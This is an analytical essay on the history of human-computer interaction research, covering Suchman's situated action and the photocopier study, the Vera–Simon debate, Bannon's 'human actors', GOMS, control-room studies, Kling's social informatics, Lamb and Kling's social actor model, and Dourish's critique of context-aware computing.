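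| Asked whether it had made "four of the first", looked at the screen and said "Okay" | Nothing | Nothing | None |
| Took out the first page | No paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | Only the copies are left to collect |
| Put in the second page | Paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again | The originals are still there |

This time the users had made a mistake, but everything looked fine. The copier displayed the next instruction as long as there was paper in the feeder, so one page was enough, and the users took the instruction as approval. Anyone who knew the copier would have been alerted by the question about "four of the first", but the message on the screen was so brief that it was true under either understanding of the job.

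By the last row they were stuck. The user read out the instruction to remove the original, and said she had done so and put in the second one. She was waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program could not finish the job until she took page two out. Suchman calls this a garden path. It is worse than a false alarm, because by the time people notice a problem, the mistake happened several steps earlier and they have good reason to think those steps were correct.

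On several tapes, users also got caught in a loop. They had to slide a small cover across the glass but pushed down the whole hinged unit instead, which reset the machine to its earlier state and brought back the previous instruction. Some did not notice they had already seen it. One user said she hadn't slid anything to the left as instructed and had "just banged it down", but both she and her partner took the new screen to mean that the step had worked.

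Suchman's explanation is that people brought habits from conversation. In conversation, if someone gives an instruction, sees the result and moves on, the result was presumably acceptable. If they repeat the instruction, the listener should either do it again or do it differently. If a learner accidentally undid a step, a human instructor would hardly ever go back to it without comment. People are also very good at finding sense in replies. Suchman describes an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel in which students asked a counsellor yes-or-no questions about their problems and got random answers. The students found coherent advice in the answers and explained contradictions by supposing, for instance, that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind.

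The tapes cannot show how common these troubles were. Suchman's account of her methods does not give the number of people she filmed, but the labels on her excerpts suggest about half a dozen recordings. She chose tasks that were likely to go wrong. Nobody did the same tasks with printed instructions for comparison, so the help system may have been better than the manual. She also decided which moments to transcribe and what they meant, although other researchers could check her interpretation against the video.

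A few cases may be enough, though, to support a claim about how such a failure happens. The transcript of the garden path contains every step, and it is hard to think of another explanation for the outcome. The cause does not seem peculiar to this copier. Any program that treats an action as a step in an assumed plan can go wrong if the action also belongs to a different plan. How often it goes wrong depends on the equipment. The designers could have made this copier ask how many pages there were, and better sensors would presumably have caught other errors. Suchman accepts that one can imagine a test for this particular mistake, but she regards such tests as substitutes for what an observer learns from listening. Designers also have to think of each test in advance.

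### Plans as resources

Suchman's report opens with a comparison between two ways of navigating, which she takes from the anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. A European navigator charts a course and tries to stay on it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an objective and steers by the wind, the waves, the stars and the sound of water on the hull. At any moment he can point to where he is going, but he cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all human action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, "however planned or unplanned".

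She calls this situated action. People work out what to do in response to circumstances, and a plan is one of the things they use to do it. A shopper, for example, uses a list to remember what to buy and to check whether she has finished. The list does not describe how to find the beans, which aisle to take first or how to choose between brands, because she can work those out in the shop. The copier's instructions also left details for the user to work out. They referred to a "document cover", and users had to discover which part of the machine that was, sometimes by pulling on several.

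Plans are therefore vague. Suchman thought this was an advantage, since much of the detail depends on circumstances that nobody knows yet, but cognitive scientists had tended to treat it as a defect they could correct by adding detail. Afterwards, people describe what they did as though they had followed the plan, leaving out the improvisation. She thought the help system's designers had confused these descriptions with the action itself.

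She does not claim that people have no plans or that plans are useless. She says her aim was to examine the ideas about action behind the copier, and she was not trying to show that Xerox had built a bad one. She also recognises that the design often worked, and for the same reason that it failed. A program that ignores who the user is and what happened earlier can give the same correct instruction to everyone who reaches a certain point.

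Some of her wording goes further, such as her claim that plans do not "determine the actual course of situated action". Almost everybody would agree with this if it means that no plan specifies every movement, but the tapes are poor evidence for the stronger reading, that plans have little influence once people start acting. The users who copied the first page on its own planned to repeat the procedure for each page, and they kept to that plan so firmly that they loaded page two before being instructed to. They had trouble because the program had assigned them a different plan.

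### Vera and Simon's objection

Suchman's work appeared as a book in 1987 and became one of the main texts of a loose movement in AI and cognitive science. Vera and Simon (1993), both at Carnegie Mellon, attacked the movement as a whole in *Situated Action*. Herbert Simon had developed, with Newell, the theory that thinking consists of operations on symbols. The paper argues that people can act as Suchman describes and still be using symbols and plans. Vera and Simon acknowledge that the writers they criticise do not all agree, and they thank Suchman for comments on a draft.

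Vera and Simon define a symbol broadly, as any pattern that stands for something and that a system can tell apart from other patterns. Their example is an experienced driver on a bend, who turns the wheel without thinking about it. Her eyes and brain have to convert a complicated scene into something like "the road curves left", which sets off something like "turn left", and her nervous system converts that into arm movements. She is unaware of most of this process, but they say that awareness has nothing to do with whether it is symbolic. So skilled people can act without deliberating, and this is no evidence against their theory.

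On planning, Vera and Simon concentrate on a passage in Suchman's book about taking a canoe through rapids. The canoeist may plan a route, Suchman wrote, but once in the water "you effectively abandon the plan" and rely on skill. Vera and Simon find this very implausible, and say that a canoeist who expects to abandon the plan should not be in the water. In their view, a good plan contains a rough path and ways to get back to it, so the canoeist can avoid a rock and then return to the path. They call this a strategy, meaning a plan in which each step depends on what is happening at the time, and they think most human plans are strategies. In a footnote they concede that Suchman had accepted that planning may put the canoeist in a good position to start.

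They also describe working systems that plan and respond to circumstances. Phoenix simulated fighting forest fires in Yellowstone National Park. Its planner worked over hours, while its bulldozers had reflexes that worked in seconds. If the wind changed, a bulldozer could move away from the fire without waiting for instructions, and the planner revised its actions when it next checked the bulldozer's position. Navlab was a robot vehicle that drove itself along half a mile of suburban road with three intersections. In one version, a neural network trained on a human driver's steering kept it on the road, and a program with a map took over when it had to choose a turn.

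Vera and Simon conclude that situated action is a useful name for symbolic systems that work in real time in complicated surroundings, and that cognitive science does not need a new language to describe it.

Vera and Simon's argument about plans is a strong reply to the canoe passage. Phoenix and Navlab show that a system can have a plan without being helpless when events depart from it, and what canoeists do is better described as following a strategy than as abandoning a plan. Their argument about symbols is less satisfying. They are willing to count the activity of a single neuron as a symbol, and with so broad a definition, it is hard to imagine any behaviour that could count against the theory.

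They do not mention the photocopier, and a more flexible planner might not have helped its users. One of their own examples, a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi, suggests why. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The program keeps no list of goals in memory. It checks the pegs, finds the largest disk that is not yet in place, and moves it if it can. If it cannot, it tries to move the largest disk in the way. If somebody interrupts it or rearranges the disks, it continues from there.

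The copier's program also ignored the past and chose the next step by comparing the present state with the goal. This works for the puzzle because everything that matters is on the pegs. At the copier, two more pages in the user's hand and her belief about how feeders work also mattered. A planner can respond to a change only if something detects it. In the garden path, every action the copier could detect fitted the plan until the users put in the second page, and by then they had gone wrong.

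### The replies

Suchman answered in the same issue with *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993). The editors of *The New Media Reader*, an anthology that reprints part of *Plans and Situated Actions*, refer readers to this reply when correcting the common misreading that she denies plans exist or says AI researchers must give them up. On their account, she wants researchers to treat plans as things that people produce and use while acting, rather than as what controls the action.

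William Clancey, a researcher at the Institute for Research on Learning in Palo Alto, took up the other half of the dispute. In *Situated Action* (1993), he accuses Vera and Simon of a category error about symbols "inside and outside". He quotes Newell, who in 1980 had called it a hypothesis that the symbols in his theory included the ones people use in everyday life. A shopper can read a list, cross things off it and argue about what it means. A definition cannot settle whether the patterns in her brain are symbols in the same sense.

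If the editors describe Suchman's view correctly, she agreed with Vera and Simon about plans more than the tone of their dispute suggests. Both sides thought that a person with a plan keeps watching what happens and decides the next step partly on that basis. They disagreed about what a plan is. Vera and Simon thought it was a set of rules stored in the head that produces each action when the circumstances call for it, while Suchman thought it was more like a map, which is useful to a traveller who can also see the ground. We cannot tell from the tapes which view is right, because either could explain why the user put in page two.

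## Bannon's argument for human actors, 1989 to 2011

Liam Bannon, an Irish researcher who had studied psychology and computer science, first met Suchman in San Diego, when she gave a guest talk about the photocopier on a course he was taking. He was working there in the early 1980s with Donald Norman, a psychologist whose group promoted "user-centered system design". The group wanted designers to think harder about the people they were designing for. But Bannon told Mattozzi (2015), in *The Pilgrimage Goes On*, that it still treated those people much as psychologists treat experimental subjects. The researchers brought them in, gave them invented tasks and measured how they did. This taught the group something about human capacities but little about what people found helpful at work.

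Bannon later moved to Aarhus, Denmark, to join researchers who designed computer systems with trade unions. He presented his essay on human actors at a conference in Skagen in August 1989, and his university issued it as a report that November. He then published a chapter, *From human factors to human actors* (Bannon, 1991), in *Design at Work*, a book on cooperative design. Its title is one of the headings from the 1989 essay, and its subtitle refers to what psychology and HCI studies can contribute to system design.

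Bannon credits the play on words between "human factors" and "human actors" to Niels Bjørn-Andersen, an information systems researcher at Copenhagen Business School, who distinguished the two in a 1986 workshop paper on office systems. Bjørn-Andersen had already given a talk asking whether human factors were "human". He published it in 1985, and his *Are ‘Human factors’ Human?* (1988) appeared in *The Computer Journal*. Bannon recalls in *‘Human-centred’ computing* (2004) that the talk matched his own experience of the field. Bannon's contribution was to develop the distinction into a programme for HCI.

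### The person as a component

Bannon begins with terminology because he thinks people who accept a term can fail to notice what it leaves out. A "factor" is something an engineer enters into an equation for the whole system. The equation can include a short attention span or a faulty memory, but not people's beliefs about life and work or their motivation for doing the job.

An actor also tries to understand what is going on. An office worker Bannon interviewed in 1983 said that people who learn a procedure by rote cannot "expand from there". Someone who understands the system a little can sometimes solve a new problem. If a system does not explain its behaviour, Bannon adds, users will often make up an explanation, as Suchman's users did at the copier.

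Bannon mainly criticizes human factors for what it leaves out. He grants that it has improved many systems and that some of its researchers do study motivation. A pilot does have a limited attention span, and ignoring it would not help him. Grudin (2005), in *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction*, writes that ergonomic flaws in aircraft, for example in the escape hatch, led to thousands of casualties. Someone designing a hatch can reasonably leave out the pilot's beliefs about life, because whether an omission matters depends on what the designer is trying to find out.

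Bannon later made a stronger objection about memory in *Reimagining HCI* (2011). He discusses projects such as Microsoft's MyLifeBits, which tried to record everything in a person's life so that they could look it up later. He replies that human memory constructs the past instead of reading it out of a store, and that forgetting is useful, for instance because it leaves room for new ideas. He also thinks that people would lose some of their freedom to talk differently in a pub than in a meeting if a machine recorded every conversation. He cites no experiments here, but if he is right, the description "faulty memory" is partly mistaken as well as incomplete, and a designer who corrects the fault may make things worse.

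Some specialists think the original complaint still applies. In *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) write that the discipline tends to treat variation in how people perform as a liability to be removed or controlled through training, procedures, design and automation.

### What Bannon wanted researchers to do

One of the four changes Bannon asked HCI researchers to make was to move from the individual to the group. Most studies looked at one person at one computer, which he considered adequate for some purposes. But researchers had come to treat this as the normal case, so systems gave little support to people who had to coordinate their work and sometimes got in their way. He later gave Mattozzi the example of a shared database. The system recorded who had looked at an entry, but its design didn't account for a user wanting to know who had looked at it before her.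 Researchers interested in such problems had held a first meeting in 1984 under the name computer-supported cooperative work, or CSCW.

Bannon also wanted researchers to move from the laboratory to the field. Psychologists had run many small controlled experiments, for instance on what to call the commands in a program. By the time they had results, the technology had sometimes changed so much that the question was obsolete. The experiments also tended to leave out things that people relied on to do the task at work, which made the findings hard to apply.

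Bannon's call to move from analysis to design was partly a complaint about how companies used human factors specialists. These specialists evaluated existing systems, wrote specifications and perhaps retouched the interface near the end, when the design was already fixed. Engineers regarded them as "add-ons". Bannon thought the specialists had encouraged this by showing little interest in the whole product. He wanted HCI to help decide how to build systems, and even which ones to build. Newell and Card had also wanted psychology to influence design, and Bannon quotes Newell's slogan about it with approval, but he disagreed with them about whether calculation was the best way to achieve this.

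Lastly, he wanted to go from user-centred to user-involved design. Norman's group had studied users, but Bannon wanted users to state their own requirements, with the specialists acting as their consultants. His reasons were both democratic and practical. Interviews and observation at the start of a project often miss what people need, perhaps because nobody can say much about a system they have never used. He therefore wanted designers to build a rough version and let people try working with it before they comment. He told Mattozzi that paper and pencil or cardboard will do, and that users get far more from trying such a mock-up than from a diagram full of lines and arrows.

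### Three claims that do not depend on each other

The essay combines a description of people as actors, a recommendation that researchers study them at work, and a view that workers should have a say in design. A reader can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two, although they fit together so well that they are easy to mistake for a single position.

Suchman shared much of Bannon's description of people, but her films show users doing tasks she had chosen, and she did not ask them to redesign the copier. A good description of workers also does not guarantee that they will be treated well. The U S WEST study of telephone operators' knowledge could help a union argue for better jobs, but it could also give the company a list of what a machine would have to do to replace the operators.

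Conversely, a researcher can adopt Bannon's method without his description of people. Project Ernestine tested the workstations in a working office with real customers, much as Bannon recommended, but its models represented each operator as a set of processors. Field research can also neglect the people it studies, even when it takes place in their homes. Bannon gives the example of sensors for old people living alone, which monitor their vital signs or alert relatives after a fall. He writes that this may save lives but does not necessarily add to a person's dignity. He found that the needs of the old people often came second to those of doctors who wanted measurements and engineers who wanted to try out sensors.

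Someone can also hold the view about treatment without holding the others. A person who believes that the mind is an information processor can still think that workers deserve interesting jobs and some control over their tools, and a union could bargain for those things without doing any fieldwork.

The claims are separate, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The weak form of the description, that people have purposes and interpret what machines do, is hard to deny, and Kieras, for one, never suggested otherwise. Bannon's opponents would dispute the claim that every useful model has to represent these purposes and interpretations, and one interview with an office worker cannot establish that claim.

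Some of the best evidence for leaving the laboratory came from researchers who used the kind of model Bannon doubted. The Boston models showed how much the length of a call depended on the customer, whom a typical laboratory study would have left out. The evidence for involving users in design is weaker. In 1989 Bannon called the Scandinavian projects a promising start, but he did not compare their systems with systems designed without users.

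By 2015 Bannon had several reservations about how participation worked in practice, which he described to Mattozzi. Some people claimed to be doing participatory design when they had only sent out a survey. Funding might last two years or less, and the prototype was not always robust enough to leave with the workers who had helped design it. By then the workers had seen a better way of working but might have no power to bring it about. People can therefore help design a system without controlling what happens to it, and they may end up worse off if taking part only raises their hopes.

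Bannon had two objections to colleagues who talked about "stupid users". He thought it was a bad way to think about other human beings. He also argued that designers who expect stupidity build interfaces that produce it, because someone who uses the system every day has no room to learn more or adapt it to her own purposes. This second objection is an empirical claim, and it seems more plausible for a daily user than for somebody who buys one ticket a year from a machine. The first is ethical and does not depend on how well restrictive interfaces work.

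### Were the barriers to GOMS fundamental?

Bannon described the work of Card, Moran and Newell as "path-breaking, but limited". It had some success in very narrow domains, he wrote, but researchers who tried to extend it had run into serious problems. He leaned towards seeing these problems as fundamental barriers to using such models in actual design, rather than as problems researchers would overcome. His reasons were that the models show what users should do, which may differ from what users actually do, and that the models cover only a small part of what people use computers for.

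Bannon cites Gray and Atwood's 1988 review of a collection of theoretical papers on HCI. The reviewers complained that the papers contained no examples of developed systems and would not convince a sceptical designer that cognitive science was relevant. Gray and Atwood later published the results of Project Ernestine with John.

These results are evidence against Bannon's pessimism. Operators' overlapping actions did make the technique hard to extend, but John largely solved that problem with CPM-GOMS. The new models then correctly predicted which workstation would be slower.

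Bannon's reasons hold up better than his conclusion. The Boston operators did almost exactly what they should, because the company taught one method and they had years of practice. Most people who write letters on a computer have no such training and choose their own methods. His point about coverage also holds up, because much of the one U S WEST toll operator's morning did not involve the kind of call that the Boston models described.

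A defender of Bannon could add that Project Ernestine was not really a case of design, because NYNEX was deciding whether to buy a machine that another company had designed. Bannon thought human factors had done too much of this kind of evaluation. I give this objection little weight, because the manufacturer had the specifications and could have used similar models to find the delay at the start of the call in time to remove it.

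So "fundamental" was too strong for trained, repetitive work, though it may be about right for offices where people decide for themselves how to do a task. Bannon also quotes Phyllis Reisner's more moderate view that models might be useful at some stage of a design but could never replace prototypes and tests with real users. Her view fits quite well with what happened at NYNEX, where people needed the trial before they would believe the models.

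In 1989 other researchers were proposing programmable user models, which would let a designer learn about human limits by programming a simulated user. Part of Bannon's worry was that designers would conclude they did not need to meet real users. A more accurate simulation would make this worse, since designers would have more reason to think the simulation was enough.

### Grudin's account of the same change

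Grudin's "The Computer Reaches Out" appeared in the same Aarhus series in December 1989, a month after Bannon's essay, and at the main HCI conference the following year. Both papers describe a field moving from the machine towards people and their work, but Grudin emphasises continuity. According to Grudin, nobody needed the term "user interface" in the 1950s, when most users were engineers and programmers. The interface then moved outward from the hardware towards the work setting, and each move required different skills and approaches to design. He thought "user interface" might become an inappropriate term again once more programs were written for groups.

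Grudin identifies five places where interface work has focused. Researchers and commercial developers may concentrate on different ones at the same time, and progress on one may influence the others, so he does not treat them as strict stages.

This helps explain how Bannon could be right about the direction of research and too pessimistic about GOMS. The problems that earlier research studied do not disappear when the focus moves outward. In Boston, the extra time came from a slow first line on the screen and a badly placed key, but their effect depended on when the operator was talking to the customer. Researchers needed to study the workstation to find the causes and the conversation to judge their effect. In this case, adding to the older work was more useful than replacing it.

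But Grudin's history cannot replace the moral part of Bannon's argument, because a company might study the whole work setting carefully and use what it learns only to make people work faster.

### Bannon's assessment in 2011

In *20 years a-growing*, Bannon (2011) called his 1991 chapter a "short polemical essay" that had seemed to resonate with readers. A popular HCI anthology had reprinted it in 1995, and he was somewhat surprised that people still cited it.

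Much of what he had asked for had happened by then. In *Reimagining HCI*, Bannon repeats a story from Panu Korhonen, an HCI researcher at Nokia. The company's engineers first asked the HCI staff to evaluate an interface and make it easy to use. Later they wanted help designing it, and after that, help finding out what users needed. Eventually they asked the staff to look at some area of life and "find us something interesting".

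Bannon had also become more generous towards human factors. He credits researchers, including some in that discipline, who had studied nuclear power plants, cockpits and air traffic control since the 1970s. They found that one person's mistake rarely causes an accident by itself, and that poor instruments, training and procedures are usually more to blame. People also compensate for technical faults and improvise when something goes wrong. This research on the reliability of whole systems had therefore produced some of the best reasons not to treat people as weak components.

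He was less sure what the field had become. It now included sociologists, designers and artists, and he wrote that, on one view, its core was "everywhere and yet nowhere". Some people saw CSCW and the other new areas as additions to HCI, much as Grudin's account would suggest. Others saw a break, in which researchers had replaced a psychological view of work with a sociological one. Bannon presents both views but seems to prefer the second.

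Some colleagues wanted to rename the field "human-centred computing". Bannon liked what the name could stand for, but warned that a new label changes nothing by itself. This is more cautious than his 1989 essay, where he claimed that replacing "factors" with "actors" produces a change of perspective.

Bannon was cautious about the research on sensors for old people. Researchers often wrote about empowering people to live independently, but they mostly studied how one person could manage alone or with formal care. They paid surprisingly little attention to how couples, relatives or neighbours might use the technology together. Bannon thought that many old people wanted easy contact with their family and neighbours, and wanted to feel they were still useful.

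## From the individual user to the member of an organisation, 1992 to 2023

In the late 1980s several groups of British researchers began to study control rooms, where a few people manage a large system from a distance. According to *Control Rooms*, a page in the University of St Andrews's computer science archive, a team at Lancaster University observed air traffic control while Christian Heath and Paul Luff did a similar study on the London Underground. Both teams studied groups of people at their ordinary work, as Bannon was asking for at the time.

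Heath and Luff described the Underground study in *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design* (1991) and *Collaboration and control* (1992). They took up a suggestion that some computer systems had failed because their designers paid too little attention to how people actually worked.

### Two colleagues in a control room

AcaWiki's summary of the 1991 paper describes the Bakerloo Line control room. The line controller tried to keep the trains to the timetable, mainly by managing the gaps between them. The divisional information assistant, who sat close by, made announcements to passengers and spoke to station managers. The team also included a second controller and a trainee assistant. A fixed diagram of the line showed where the trains were, monitors showed the platforms, and everybody used the same paper timetable.

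The controller and the assistant had quite different formal jobs, but each relied on overhearing the other. Suppose a train stops in a tunnel and the controller calls the driver of the train behind it. The assistant hears the controller's half of the call, looks up at the diagram and sees which platforms will have the longest wait. She can start announcing the delay there before the call ends, without being asked. Heath and Luff call this monitoring "surreptitious" because each person follows the other's work while appearing to attend only to their own.

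People also made their work easier to follow. In a serious disruption, the controller rearranged the service by making temporary marks on the timetable. Controllers muttered numbers to themselves while working out the changes, and the assistant could hear what they were considering and prepare for it.

In one case, a controller was on the phone and not reacting to a crisis on the railway line, so the assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the diagram and a monitor to draw his attention to it. Speaking aloud would have been clearer, but it would have meant openly correcting a colleague about his own job. The glances could only work on somebody who knew what had happened on the line earlier in the day, because the diagram showed where the trains were but not what had already gone wrong.

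A model of either person alone would miss most of this. A CPM-GOMS chart of the controller's work would show the muttering as a few seconds of speech with no effect, and a designer might remove it. A chart of the assistant's work would show the glances as eye movements of about 200 milliseconds each. It would include the announcement but not the reason for it, which was in someone else's phone call. An analyst could put both people on one chart and link the call to the announcement, but would first have to know that the assistant was listening, which the job descriptions do not mention. In a later chapter, *Team work*, Heath and Luff observe that designers of technology for groups have tended to rely on such formal descriptions of roles, responsibilities and tasks.

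Based on the study, Heath and Luff thought giving each person their own screen would make colleagues less aware of each other, because someone at the next desk learns nothing from seeing a colleague glance at a private screen. To a designer thinking about one user at a time, separate screens look like an obvious improvement. Heath and Luff proposed that people keep writing on the timetable, but with electronic pens, so that everyone who needed a change would get it immediately.

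They based this on recordings, observation and interviews. The recordings are good evidence that people in the room used what they overheard, but weaker evidence of how much the railway depended on it. Nobody separated the controller from the assistant and measured the delays, so we don't know how much private screens would have disrupted the Underground.

### Cockpits and city governments

Edwin Hutchins, who had also worked with Norman in San Diego, developed a general theory for cases like this, which he called distributed cognition. In his view, a group of people and their instruments can together remember or calculate something that no member remembers or calculates alone.

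One of Hutchins's examples, from 1995, is an airline crew preparing to land. The safe speeds depend on the plane's weight, so a pilot looks them up on a card and the crew set small movable markers around the edge of the airspeed dial. After that, they only have to compare the needle with the markers. Either pilot could forget the speeds and the crew could still fly at the right ones. While the wartime psychologists at Wright Field had asked how well a pilot reads a dial, Hutchins asked how the whole cockpit keeps track of a speed, which depends only partly on the pilot's memory.

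The theory works best when everybody in the group wants the same thing. Two pilots both want to land safely, and a controller and an assistant want the trains to run. Members of larger organisations, however, often compete for money and authority. Researchers had for some time been studying the role of computers in those organisations.

Rob Kling, a pioneer of this research, and Walt Scacchi had published an article called "The Web of Computing" in 1982. They argued that understanding a computer system meant including the people who ran it, the rules about who could use it, the equipment it depended on and the history of these arrangements. They opposed treating the system as a separate object with effects of its own. In *A Social Informatics Perspective on Socio-Technical Networks*, Lamb, Sawyer and Kling (2000) name these "web models" as a source for later research on networks of people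 and technology.

Some of the evidence came from American city governments in the 1970s, which Kling describes in *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* (2000). He and his colleagues wanted to find out how computers affected work and the distribution of power. The cities had organised their computing very differently. In some, the city manager's office or the finance department controlled the programmers and lent them to other departments. In others, departments such as police and planning had their own machines and staff, and more of the systems suited those departments' managers. A manager who wanted a new system had to deal with this whole arrangement, which the researchers called the local computing package.

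The way a city used its systems, for instance in annual budget hearings, tended to strengthen whichever groups already controlled the package. So there was no single answer to whether computers centralise organisations or improve work. On average, clerks did worse than professionals, but secretaries sometimes did better than the women who processed transactions in the back rooms of banks and insurance companies, though all of these workers might have been using similar equipment. Kling attributes much of the difference to how much power each occupation had.

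In such organisations it can be hard to say who the user is. Suppose a police officer fills in a form, a clerk types it into the computer, a programmer writes a program to count the forms, and a captain takes the count to a budget hearing. Grudin's host at the management school would have called the captain the user, and Grudin would have chosen the clerk. *Exploring sociotechnical interaction with Rob Kling*, a survey of Kling's main ideas, describes doubt about the category of user as the corollary of one of them, the "production lattice".

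### Why Lamb and Kling wanted to replace the user

In 2003, Roberta Lamb and Kling made the fullest case for a different concept in an article in *MIS Quarterly*, a leading information systems journal. Many studies in their field tried to explain why people choose one technology over another, using cognitive models of an individual and examining the criteria behind the choice. In *From Users to Social Actors*, an earlier version of the article, Lamb and Kling grant that this research had improved understanding of what makes an information resource suit the people who use it.

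They object that it leaves out most of what people do when they use a computer at work. People have several roles and use several programs while producing something for, or with, other people. Lamb and Kling say, as Bannon did, that such people are not primarily users. They call the concept "socially thin" and, in the earlier version, also "somewhat pejorative". A model of individual choice also requires someone with criteria and the freedom to apply them. This describes Grudin's traveller quite well, but an employee may have little say over which systems she uses or what she uses them for.

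They proposed the term "social actor" for a person whose use of technology depends on organisational ties, roles and identities. The evidence came from a study of online information services, the databases of news, patents, court records and company reports that businesses paid to search before the Web was widespread. Forecasters had repeatedly overestimated how many people would use these services.

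Between October 1995 and March 1997, Lamb interviewed people at 26 California firms in law, real estate and biotechnology. *Transitioning Toward an Internet Culture*, by Lamb and Poster, describes how she chose firms of different sizes and wealth, including some that did not use online services. She asked what sources of information each firm used, including printed sources and personal contacts. People kept bringing up other organisations, and they often connected changes in how they gathered data with changes in the firm's relations with a client, partner or regulator.

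People could dislike databases and still search them every day for their jobs. A biotechnology company that wanted approval for a drug had to satisfy the US Food and Drug Administration that the doctors running its trials were competent, so somebody at the company collected the doctors' publications and qualifications. Law firms looked up judges, possible clients and the other side's expert witnesses. Brokers compared a property with its competitors for an investor.

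In *Informational environments*, Lamb, King and Kling (2003) conclude from this study that firms that work with advanced technology and face many rules and established practices have far more reason to go online than low-tech firms in unregulated industries. If so, the forecasters may have been wrong partly because they considered how useful a database could be but not who would ask the firm for the information in it.

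A second study, of networks inside firms, illustrates how little one person's choice may matter. An attorney at an international law firm wanted an encrypted website for exchanging documents with colleagues in London. The European attorneys thought this was reckless. The idea was dropped, and the client paid for faxes and for shipping papers across the Atlantic. The firm later built such a site, mainly to impress prospective clients in the technology business. A survey of the attorney's preferences would not have predicted either decision.

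The interviews have limits. Lamb asked people about their firms, so their answers naturally focused on those firms. The evidence from 26 firms in three industries shows that outside relations can shape the use of technology, but not how much individual taste matters. Two brokers in the same office, with the same clients, might still search very differently.

### One librarian in four dimensions

The social actor has four dimensions. Affiliations are a person's ties, through an employer or a profession, to clients, competitors, regulators and others. Environments are the rules, established practices and places that limit what an organisation can do. Interactions are the ways people exchange information and resources with members of other organisations. Identities include both how people present themselves and how others describe them. Lamb and Poster call these avowed and ascribed identity,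 and note that the two are rarely the same.

A law firm librarian in the 1990s study had worked on a trial in another part of the state. Court usually finished at about half past four, and the lawyers then told the librarian whom the defence would call the next day. The librarian spent the evening searching for information about those witnesses and faxed it to the attorney, who had it in court the next morning.

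Suppose a librarian in this position has been working on a trial about a spinal implant for a month, and a program has recorded all her searches and used them to build a profile of her preferences. The table compares the two descriptions, with some invented details.

| Dimension | The librarian's situation | What the profile contains |
|---|---|---|
| Affiliations | Her firm is opposing a surgeon this month, so she looks for weaknesses in his record | She prefers articles that criticise the surgeon |
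| Environments | The court sits until half past four, and the lawyers need the results by morning | She likes to work in the evening and will pay for fast results |
| Interactions | The attorney is away from the office and has a fax machine; some searches would alert the other side | She prefers fax to email and is not interested in credit reports |
| Identities | Her colleagues know her as somebody who can find anything overnight | She is an expert on spinal surgery, or a patient |

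The entry about credit reports comes from something the law firms told Lamb. Dun & Bradstreet, a company that sells financial reports on businesses, informed a business whenever somebody asked about it, so lawyers who did not want the other party to know looked elsewhere. A record of their searches would not show this reason, because it would not include the Dun & Bradstreet searches they avoided.

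The last entry is also plausible. One organisation in the second study had a program that identified experts among its staff from the documents they had produced. Its IT director said the program could potentially also use records of the websites people visited. With those records, the program would identify the librarian as an expert on whatever the opposing lawyers were about to bring up.

Every entry in the profile fits her behaviour, and the profile would predict her searches well while the trial lasts. But suppose the trial ends and the firm wants to hire the same surgeon as a witness in another case. She now looks for articles that will impress a jury. The profile would still put the critical ones at the top, which no longer suits her search even though her personal tastes have not changed.

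The program might do no better if it asked the librarian what she wants instead of guessing. She might truthfully answer that she wants to go home at five. That would not help anyone predict what she will do this evening or decide what the program should do for her, because the attorney is relying on her and the client is paying them both. Most of what the profile omits is about other people: who asked for the search, what they will do with it, and who can tell her to stop.

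The defender could also add these facts to the profile, with one field for the current case and another for the side the firm is on. That seems enough to fix the mistake about the surgeon. Lamb and Kling's dimensions can help a designer think of fields to add, but not judge when the profile has enough of them.

### Applying the model to data

The model was also relatively new, and researchers who wanted to use it had few guidelines or examples to follow. Rowlands (2009), in *A social actor understanding of the institutional structures at play in information systems development*, explains how he applied it in a project about how organisations develop information systems. At the elementary level, he matched passages in the transcripts to parts of the model. At a higher level, he used the model to connect separate observations in a broader scheme.

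It is easy, perhaps too easy, to match passages to the four dimensions. The lawyers' call to the librarian at half past four counts as interaction because it is how she gets the names, but also as environment because the court's hours determine when it comes. Two researchers could reasonably classify it differently, and it is hard to think of a passage about working life that would fit none of the dimensions. Nothing in a transcript could prove the four dimensions wrong, whereas the trial in Boston could have disproved the models of the telephone workstations.

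They are still useful as a checklist, which can stop a researcher from overlooking the client or the regulator. The conclusion about industries is also easier to test than the model itself, because somebody could count how often firms in regulated and unregulated industries go online.

### Can a program store the context?

By the early 2000s designers had a practical reason to care about people's circumstances. Computers were moving off the desk and into phones, rooms and everyday objects, a development researchers called ubiquitous computing. A device that its owner carried around might work better if it could detect where it was and who was nearby. An electronic tourist guide, for example, could adapt its display to the visitor's surroundings.

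In 2004, Paul Dourish, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, questioned the idea of context behind this work. His *What We Talk About When We Talk About Context* collects earlier definitions, most of which are lists. One consists of location, identity, environment and time. A broader one from 1994 includes lighting, noise, the cost of communication and even "whether you are with your manager or with a co-worker".

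He finds that these definitions all treat context as a kind of information, which a program can store. They assume that designers can decide beforehand what it includes for a particular application, and that this stays the same from one occasion to the next. They also treat context as separate from the activity, so that a conversation is one thing and the room where it happens is another.

Dourish rejects all of these, and explains why with the example of two people talking about a book. The author's other work and an upcoming visit to a local bookshop are in the background, but either could become the subject at any moment. The room is also context until one of them says that it is too public and they should go somewhere else, which makes it the subject. A designer could not have settled in advance what counts as context, because the speakers settle it as they talk. For Dourish, context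 is therefore a relation between things and an activity, and people produce that relation during the activity.

What people notice also depends on their skills. In an example Dourish develops from Etienne Wenger's work on learning, an apprentice shoemaker arrives at a workshop and sees pieces of leather of different sizes and colours. After some years he sees which piece will last and which is easy to work. Features that meant nothing to him on the first day now affect what he does, so a list of relevant features made that day would have left them out.

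This was awkward for designers who had cited Suchman's work on situated action as a reason for adding sensors. They took her to mean that programs needed more information about people's circumstances. Dourish thinks her argument was about the status of any model of those circumstances, so adding variables to the model does not answer it. He traces the misunderstanding to two traditions in social science that he considers incompatible. In the first, which engineers inherit, researchers look for objective, simplified descriptions that hold across many occasions. In the second, they argue that social facts exist only through people continually interpreting what they and others are doing.

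Designers can reply that a program responds only to what it represents, so a context-aware device needs some variables. An incomplete list may still be good enough. A visitor standing in front of a castle probably wants to read about the castle, so a guide that uses only her location will usually be right. The designer can also add variables when the guide is wrong. Dourish accepts part of this reply. He writes that software systems are representational, and he does not suggest that designers should ignore context.

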